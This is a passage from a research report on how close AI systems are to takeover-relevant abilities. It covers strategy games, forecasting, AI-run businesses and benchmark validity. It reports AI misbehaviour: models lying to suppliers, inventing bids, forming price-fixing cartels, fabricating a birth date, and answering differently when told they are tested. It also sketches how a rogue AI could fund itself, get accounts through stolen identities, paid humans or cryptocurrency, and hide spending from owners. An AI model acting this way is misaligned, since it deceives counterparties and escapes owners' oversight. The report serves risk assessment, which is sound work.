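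Leading language models then had to pick the better of two positions in Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. They were right on 77 to 82% of ordinary pairs but only 26 to 34% of traps, in which the visible score was misleading. Random guessing would get 50%. Warning the models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps to 32 to 38% at most. They seem to have relied largely on the visible score. The "better" position was usually the one from which Freeciv's built-in computer players went on to score higher, so the other position might sometimes have been better for a stronger player.

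Tests of strategy and judgement often have no agreed right answer. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) measures how often models make the same choices as people in simulated geopolitical crises. This can't show whether a model makes better choices than people. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from 92 pairs of proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. A model that disagreed with a quarter of the answers might therefore be as good a judge as the researchers.

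### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. The game tests tactics, alliances and betrayal, but on a small board with fixed rules and a clear way to win.

In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players it was an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a small language model turned the plans into messages.

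Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later ran 24 games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), and found that Cicero's strength was mainly tactical. Cicero won 20 games, but it filled every seat without a human player, 99 of 168 in total, so it would have won about 14 if it had been no better than the people. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to change a person's planned move, compared with 21.1% when people tried this with each other.

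Players in those games knew that an AI was taking part. They suspected Cicero's messages were lies twice as often as they suspected messages from humans, although Cicero broke its promises less often than humans did. An AI looking for human allies might face similar distrust if people knew it was an AI.

Cicero could play only Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models with no special training. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of a small, fairly weak model. More capable models usually did better, but the instructions also mattered a great deal. More aggressive instructions raised one small model's wins from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10, so a poor result may understate what a model can do.

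Negotiating with a model is also quite different from negotiating with a person. In a separate test of persuasion, one of the most effective tactics was to send the other model a fake command from an administrator and tell it to obey.

Newer tests are designed to separate the skills that Diplomacy combines. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) uses a simpler conquest game to study temporary alliances, because Diplomacy is so complex that planning matters more than coordination. *TradeWar* (2026) tests bargaining over trade in a simplified setting that isn't meant to predict real policy.

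### Nuclear crises and empires

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The game tests prediction, bluffing and reputation, but leaves out allies, advisers and the public.

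The models bluffed without being told to. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved it usually went further than announced. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. In one of these games, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took an earlier unfulfilled threat by GPT-5.2 as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

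Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. This would be a serious weakness in a real struggle for power, where making a concession can preserve the chance to try again.

These results come from very few games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two models were evenly matched in every game, a complete reversal like this would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Also, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else about those scenarios could explain the difference.

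Civilization tests whether an agent can follow and revise a plan over a much longer game. The agents that Andrews and colleagues tested won only 3 of 23 games against the game's built-in computer players, all in the scenario meant to test baseline competence. The agents carried out only 48 to 66% of their written plans within ten turns, though they may have been right to drop some of the others.

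The instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns, when a check would have revealed the threat. Human players see much of this information on the screen without asking for it, so the agents had a harder task.

Better scaffolding could fix some of these problems. *SAGA* (2026) describes a system that plays a similar game, making separate plans for areas such as diplomacy and city development and writing down lessons after each game. The system played consistently better in its fifth game than in its first on four maps.

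### Forecasting and choosing experiments

AI does much better at two parts of strategy that provide more feedback, which are predicting events and deciding what to try next.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In the 2023 forecasting study, both groups thought it unlikely that AI would forecast better than the median of ten superforecasters by 2030. Parity in 2026 would put AI just short of that milestone with four years left.

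Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the best AI's Brier score on market questions at 0.059 in April, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The April figures predate the July results, but the objection about old human forecasts still applies. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

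The market questions may also reward forecasters for copying the market's current price, which they are given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Even a perfect score would measure only part of strategy, because nobody in ForecastBench is trying to mislead the forecaster. In the nuclear simulations, models often predicted their opponents well until an opponent changed its behaviour.

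*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose AI experiments. The model proposed experiments on eight research problems and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant, so programming ability did not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

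Any strategist needs to learn from results and choose the next step, and the experiment isolates this one skill. But the researchers supplied the problems, scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes, and there was no opponent. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new idea, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

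Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research that AI agents propose with the research that people later did. Experts judged the proposals that matched no later research to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers that the agents had not anticipated.

| Test | Part of strategy | Opponents | Trials | When the result is known |
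|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero at Diplomacy | Tactics and alliances | People | 40 games | End of the game |
| General-purpose models at Diplomacy | Tactics and alliances | Six copies of a small model | 20 games per model | End of the game |
| Nuclear crises | Prediction, bluffing and reputation | Another model or a copy | 21 games | End of the game |
| Civilization VI | Following and revising a long plan | Built-in computer players | 23 games | End of the game |
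| ForecastBench | Predicting events | None | Hundreds of questions | Days to months later |
| TasteVal | Choosing what to try next | None | Up to 48 runs per model | After each experiment |

Cicero's test is the only one in the table with human opponents. The other three tests with opponents can't show how today's general-purpose models would do against a human strategist.

### Whether strategy will follow from general ability

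Many people expect strategic ability to improve along with other abilities, since it relies on reasoning, memory and an understanding of people. The Diplomacy results offer some support for this. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking of chatbots. That would explain about 42% of the variation in their scores, though only against weak opponents. Jaffe and Sherburn also suggest that general progress may be making models better at choosing experiments, without developers training them for it.

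The counterargument is that AI will improve more slowly at strategy than at other skills because strategy provides so little feedback. METR's latest tests showed that models have improved fastest on work that a program can grade, and no program can grade an attempt to build a coalition.

Simulations can supply some of the missing feedback. Liu and colleagues saved Freeciv positions, played each one forward several times, and trained a small model on the results. The model chose the better position in 77.5% of scoreboard traps, more than twice the rate of the leading models, and also did well under rules it had not seen in training. Real events such as elections can't be replayed, so they don't provide this kind of feedback.

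Simulation is also less useful when a player needs human allies. Programs can learn excellent chess by playing against themselves, but Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this can fail in games that require cooperation, because the AI may develop habits that people don't understand or expect. They therefore used records of human games to keep Cicero's play similar to people's. This suggests AI will improve faster at contests with fixed rules than at politics.

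The lag might be short for some skills. The two models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested without a visible score lost similar shares of their efficiency, so there is no sign that progress is slower without one. Efficiency on the ordinary version has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model that loses half its efficiency without the score is about three months behind. The lag would probably be much longer for plans whose results take years to appear.

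### Reaching other milestones without strategy

An AI can reach other milestones and still be a poor strategist. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on METR's long tasks and in Palisade's replication test, but it lost six games of Civilization to the game's built-in players. GPT-5.4, which also produced working copies in Palisade's test, lost all eight of its games. Such a system could break into many networks but reveal itself before gaining lasting power.

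Gains in strategic ability could also go unnoticed. If a new model would beat its predecessor 60% of the time, a 20-game match would give a statistically significant result only about 13% of the time. Publication also takes time. Jaffe and Sherburn say that progress in choosing experiments sped up starting in December 2025, but their paper came out ten months later.

Models may also reason differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in various scenarios. Adding a sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 models without that sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on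 12 when it was added. The experiment measured willingness rather than skill and doesn't show that any model was being deceptive. But a test could underestimate how much a model relies on strategic reasoning elsewhere if the model is told the test's purpose.

Testing single decisions would make sudden improvements easier to detect. Replaying one important turn of Diplomacy uses about an eightieth as much text as playing the whole game, according to Duffy and colleagues, so testers can run many more trials. They could also give every new model thousands of scoreboard traps. If a general-purpose model's score on these traps rose from 30% to 70% without special training, that would be good evidence that it had become better at judging long-term prospects. Testers would still need whole games to find out whether it could carry out a plan, which the Civilization agents often failed to do.

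## Trials of AI agents that earn and spend money

Running a real business takes planning over months, as Civilization does, but it can also earn money. An AI system acting without human support would need money for computing power, online services and people to do what it can't. It could steal computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, but the owners would have a reason to take their machines back, while a company that rents out servers has much less reason to object to a paying customer.

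Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses to find out when AI could gather resources on its own. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports the company's concern that an AI with harmful goals could use its earnings to pursue those goals. So far, agents have made money in simulations and from vending machines in offices, but they have mostly lost money when they had to attract customers from the general public.

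### Simulated vending machines

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. When the company began building the test in late 2024, models struggled to carry out several actions in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

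The current version, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the rules. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It finds suppliers online and negotiates by email with them, some of whom overcharge or switch the goods. It also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, a rough stand-in for a computing bill. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

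TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182, a gain of about $29 a day. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times as much. The comparison is rough because Opus 5 may have set its record in a version of the test with competing agents.

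Opus 5 made some of its money by inventing bids from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 similarly lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

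Making a competitor dependent is closer to taking power than earning a large balance, though the model had been instructed to maximise profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. One model's result isn't enough to establish that honesty reduced its earnings. If it did, tests of well-behaved models would understate how much a dishonest model could earn.

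### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that clients have paid for. The projects come from 358 people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. One project is to redesign an engagement ring, and another is to animate an advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the average price to $632.60. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

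When the index launched in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. At launch, nearly half of the failed projects involved amateurish work, and more than a third were incomplete. GPT-5.5, one of the newer models, made a crude 3D model of a bathroom design and used an image generator to fake a picture of it.

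These results allow a rough estimate of whether freelancing would be profitable. If Fable 5 is equally likely to succeed at every price, and clients pay only for acceptable work, it would bring in about $100 per attempt at an average project (15.8% of $632.60). The testers let it spend up to $150 per project. Opus 4.8 would bring in about $53 per attempt, with a limit of $50. The weaker model might therefore come closer to covering its costs, though both often spent less than the limit. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would bring in about $32 per attempt.

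A freelancer also has to know when work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, and that adding a second agent as a critic helped. But the AI judge it built to replace human judges accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. An agent with such poor judgement would annoy many clients, and Upwork might ban it.

The index leaves out finding clients and talking to them. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even high scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. But newer models would probably score higher on the index. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best pass rate, 45.9%, on 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

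### Vending machines, a shop and a café

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025, the shop's funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude gave away stock, turned down good deals and at one point wrote as though it had a body. The second phase went better, but nobody can tell which change helped, because, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles were all introduced together.

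By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and that people could restock the machines for a fee. technews reports that the best models were running such machines at a profit by the end of the year. Around the same time, however, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded one to give away everything it had, and it went bankrupt. An AI that depends on its income would have to deal with customers who try to manipulate it in this way.

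In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Five months after opening, Luna had $60,000 left, and the shop was taking in far less than the AI cost to run. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visitor who found no other customers and nothing useful for sale. At a loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would run out about two years before the lease ends, though some of the early spending probably went toward opening the shop.

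Luna, an AI store manager, hired two people, one of whom told a reporter, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Luna mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to pick it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of its own lateness policy before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

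Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, including $317 from a start-up that paid to have a pastry named after itself, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. In September 2026 both the café and the shop were still losing money, partly because of rent and wages.

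### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed those costs by letting agents choose their own businesses and run them online. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. They opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

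Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. It advertised little, and it turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business. Fable 5.2 lost $203 per business but made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

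Fable 5.2 may have been closer to a profit than its loss suggests. It took in $698 and spent about $1,711 across its five businesses. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, it would have taken in about $1,642 and almost broken even. Eleven sales over three days are too few to be confident about this, and demand for Christmas products won't last.

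| Trial | Length | Starting money | Result | Human help | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 (Opus 5) | Simulated year | $500 | $11,182 on average | None | Inventing suppliers' bids |
| Remote Labor Index (Fable 5) | Up to 24 hours per project | Up to $150 of computing per project | 15.8% of projects acceptable | Testers supplied the projects | Amateurish or incomplete work |
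| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | $1,000 | Lost more than $200 | Restocking | Giving away stock |
| Andon Market | First five months | $100,000 | $60,000 left | Lease, staff and legal employer | Stocking things few people want |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | $1,000 per business | Lost $183 per business on average | Accounts and payment systems | Too few buyers |

AI agents have also raised money through donations. In the AI Village, a public project in which agents share a group chat and each have a computer, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity over 30 days in 2025. But people may have donated because the experiment was unusual, in which case they would have less reason to give if such requests became common.

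### What one copy would have to earn

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at about $2.50 to $4 an hour. One copy would therefore need to earn $60 to $96 a day, after its other expenses, to pay for its hardware. A larger model that needed eight H100s would have to earn $480 to $768 a day.

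Opus 5 made $29 a day in Vending-Bench after the simulation charged it for tokens, which is less than the cheapest H100 costs per day. Typical runs produce 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000. Adding that back gives about $46 to $57 a day, still slightly less than the cost of the H100. In the real trial, Fable 5.2's businesses each lost about $63 a day before any computing costs.

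Freelancing looks more promising. An agent that matched Fable 5's success rate and attempted one average project a day would earn about $100, just enough to pay for the GPU. But it would need a new client every day, and Qwen3.6-27B is a much weaker model than Fable 5.

The agent could also cut its costs by sharing a GPU with other agents and splitting the rent, since a GPU can handle several requests at once. If four agents shared one, each would need only $15 to $24 a day. These figures suggest that an open model could soon support itself if it were as good at business as today's best models and found steady work. It could earn far more from crime, such as ransomware.

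### Accounts, contracts and willing humans

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't open a bank account, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. Andon Labs did these things for its agents. For example, it legally employs the staff at Andon Market (Fortune, 2026). In Stockholm, its agent Mona had to deal with a food business registration, the landlord's approval and a $13,000 deposit. Banks also have to check who their customers are, and websites can close an account they suspect is run by a program.

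The three models in the newest trial responded very differently to such barriers. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, while Neon twice made one up and did tasks that the others had passed to a person. Barriers like these hold back honest agents more than dishonest ones. The trial's rules also banned agents from contacting strangers to sell to them, but an AI acting against its developers could ignore such a rule.

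A bank that asks for a passport and a photograph would not accept a made-up birth date, but it might accept a stolen identity. An AI could also pay someone to open accounts for it. That person could keep the money, since the AI couldn't take them to court, but paying in instalments would give them a reason to stay honest. Anyone the AI hired this way might also go to the police.

AI agents can avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency, because a program can create a wallet without proving its identity. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. The chatbot's holdings later rose to more than $1 million on paper because of a cryptocurrency it promoted. This is far more than any of the businesses above made, but the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, supervised the account. The money also came from the chatbot's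 fame, which other agents could not count on having.

People may remove many of the barriers themselves. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a service that lets people hand a company over to AI agents with email, a phone and banking. Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. An AI running a company would already have bank-approved accounts, so it might only need to hide some of its spending from the owner.

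### Acting in the physical world

An AI with money can hire people for physical work, as Luna and Mona did, but people can refuse, quit or tell others about the work. Robots would avoid this problem if an AI could operate them. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested whether an AI could do so, using a four-legged robot and a beach ball. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts had tried to program the robot to fetch the ball, one with access to Claude and one without.

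The researchers later gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 averaged less than 10 minutes over three trials. A researcher only had to plug in the laptop, enter the first instruction, and approve commands and new tasks.

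Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push. People using a hand controller had done this by watching where the ball went and correcting their next move, but neither team had managed to write a program that did it. A researcher with more robotics experience did write one, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could too, with more time and better scaffolding.

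The experiment is good evidence that AI can quickly learn to connect to and program an unfamiliar robot. It provides little evidence about whether AI could do the harder physical work it would need to do to be independent of people, such as repairing a power station. The robot also came ready-made, with a controller and working sensors.

### From earning a living to rivalling a state

An agent that covers its own costs could run for years without being a threat to anyone. If each copy made $40 a day more than it spent, a thousand copies would make $14.6 million a year in profit, enough to bribe people or rent a good deal of computing power. Making $10 billion a year, still much less than a major power spends on its armed forces, would take about 685,000 copies, and each would need enough customers.

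Customers would probably run out long before that, because the copies would compete with each other and with everyone else's AI. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative work rose by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. Clients can also skip the freelancer and use a chatbot themselves. As models improve, an AI might be able to do much more work, but most of it might pay very little.

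An AI that found something scarce to sell or traded better than other investors could avoid this problem. Its fortune would still depend on banks, courts and governments that could freeze it, so the AI would have to turn the money into something harder to take away, such as weapons or loyal allies, before those institutions realised what it was doing.

An AI may gain control of money faster by being trusted with other people's than by earning its own. A large company that let an AI manage its purchasing could give the AI control of billions of dollars, even if the AI couldn't run a shop at a profit. The AI would still have to misuse the money without the company noticing, and the trials above didn't test whether it could.

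## How well test scores predict results outside the test

AI agents make money in a simulated vending business, but they lost money in all 15 real businesses they started in November 2026. Gaps like this prompt the objection that success in a controlled setting is poor evidence of power in the world. To judge how serious these gaps are, researchers can compare models' scores across different tests, and compare those scores with results when people use the models for real work. Scores on most tests have risen together. In software development, where there is the most field evidence, AI has probably increased real output, but by much less than measures of coding alone would suggest.

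### Whether abilities rise together

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They developed *factor analysis* to measure how much of the variation in scores a few underlying abilities could explain. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Maimon and colleagues' *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, so it doesn't imply that models think as people do.

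The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In the simplest version, it looks for a single number per model that reproduces the whole table as accurately as possible. The share of the variation that this number explains shows how far one general factor dominates. If there are k benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

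*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks across 96 versions of recent models. One component explained 79% of the variation in scores. With 12 benchmarks, it would explain 8% if the scores were unrelated, 54% if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79.

Other studies give similar results. The share was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models, compared with 40 to 60% for human intelligence tests. But that analysis used only five benchmarks, and even unrelated scores would have given 20%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only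 about half, using a larger but less complete set of scores.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer phones have better cameras and longer-lasting batteries, so the two would be correlated across all phones even if they had nothing to do with each other. Epoch AI warns that the same thing happens with benchmarks whose results span many years. Zhu tried to correct for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, and the general factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

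Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next strongest pattern, which was only borderline significant, separated out models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

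In the deep world, a milestone could be useful evidence without resembling a takeover. An AI that could finish month-long software projects would probably have made similar progress in persuasion and strategy, so reaching one milestone would help to estimate when the others will be reached. Zhou and Freeman reasoned this way when they used a general index to predict when small models could replicate. In the contingent world, an ability improves when somebody pays to improve it. Few customers want an AI that can sustain a conspiracy for years, but companies will pay for agents that negotiate, plan and work with other agents. Many of the abilities needed for a takeover could therefore still arrive at about the same time, as long as the investment continues.

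Zhu also tested how well some scores predict others by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other 11. On four benchmarks of paid work or multi-step tasks, a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores, while release date and scale alone explained 46%. Using three factors instead of the average raised the share explained to 81%, though some statistical methods showed no improvement.

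One office-work or coding milestone is therefore a fairly good guide to another. It may be a much worse guide to abilities that these benchmarks leave out, such as building a coalition or hiding from a security team. GPT-6 Astra solved far more hacking challenges than its predecessor but scored almost the same on evasion. Even scores on conventional benchmarks can be almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

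The general factor extends beyond tests with one right answer. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compared 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The share was higher on tests judged by a language model (85.5%) than on tests scored by formula (73.6%), so some of the agreement may come from bias in the judging. The study also doesn't show that creativity rises with coding or hacking ability.

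Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three, while Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues found eight. The number depends partly on the rule for excluding small factors. For estimating when AI will reach a milestone, it matters more whether the abilities AI still lacks follow the general factor, and benchmarks can't show that until they test those abilities.

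### What benchmarks measure

Scores could also agree because the tests share the same faults. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found at least one weakness in almost every paper.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Nearly half the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured the ability it was meant to measure. About a fifth didn't define the ability, and nearly half of the rest used a definition that other researchers dispute.

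At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest. Because the contest bans calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. About 38% of the benchmarks reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and models may have seen the answers during training.

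The review covers papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the replication and hacking tests that companies and institutes have run since. Those newer tests have some of the same faults, though, such as unrealistic targets and small samples. The review also relied heavily on judgement, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them assessed.

Fewer than a third of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much to discount a score, which might be nearly right or wrong by a factor of 30.

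### From coding to finished software

Software development is the best place to make that comparison, because companies use AI heavily and keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made developers 21 to 56% faster in randomised trials on isolated programming tasks. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that was closer to normal work. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2 to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

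METR began a second trial that August with newer models. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but it can't say by how much, because developers withheld many tasks where AI would have helped most.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also left out because they were harder to describe neatly. Field trials can therefore understate what AI does, just as tests can overstate it.

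He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of code changes they completed. Ten months later, the average developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for company-wide shifts. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

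Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, output rose by 12%, an increase that could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown, since its developers were working on mature projects they already knew well.

With the extra code, each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written review comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Reassuringly, the company didn't have to undo changes more often, but He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

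Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

One would expect this if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 55% as long (0.5 + 0.05), so it is finished about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project could go at most twice as fast until the other work sped up too.

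AI companies' own research shows a similar gap. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the first trial.

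| Source | Measure closest to the coding | Measure further from it |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 46% more code changes, attributed to AI | Value of the extra code not measured |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 180% more coding activity | 30% more releases |
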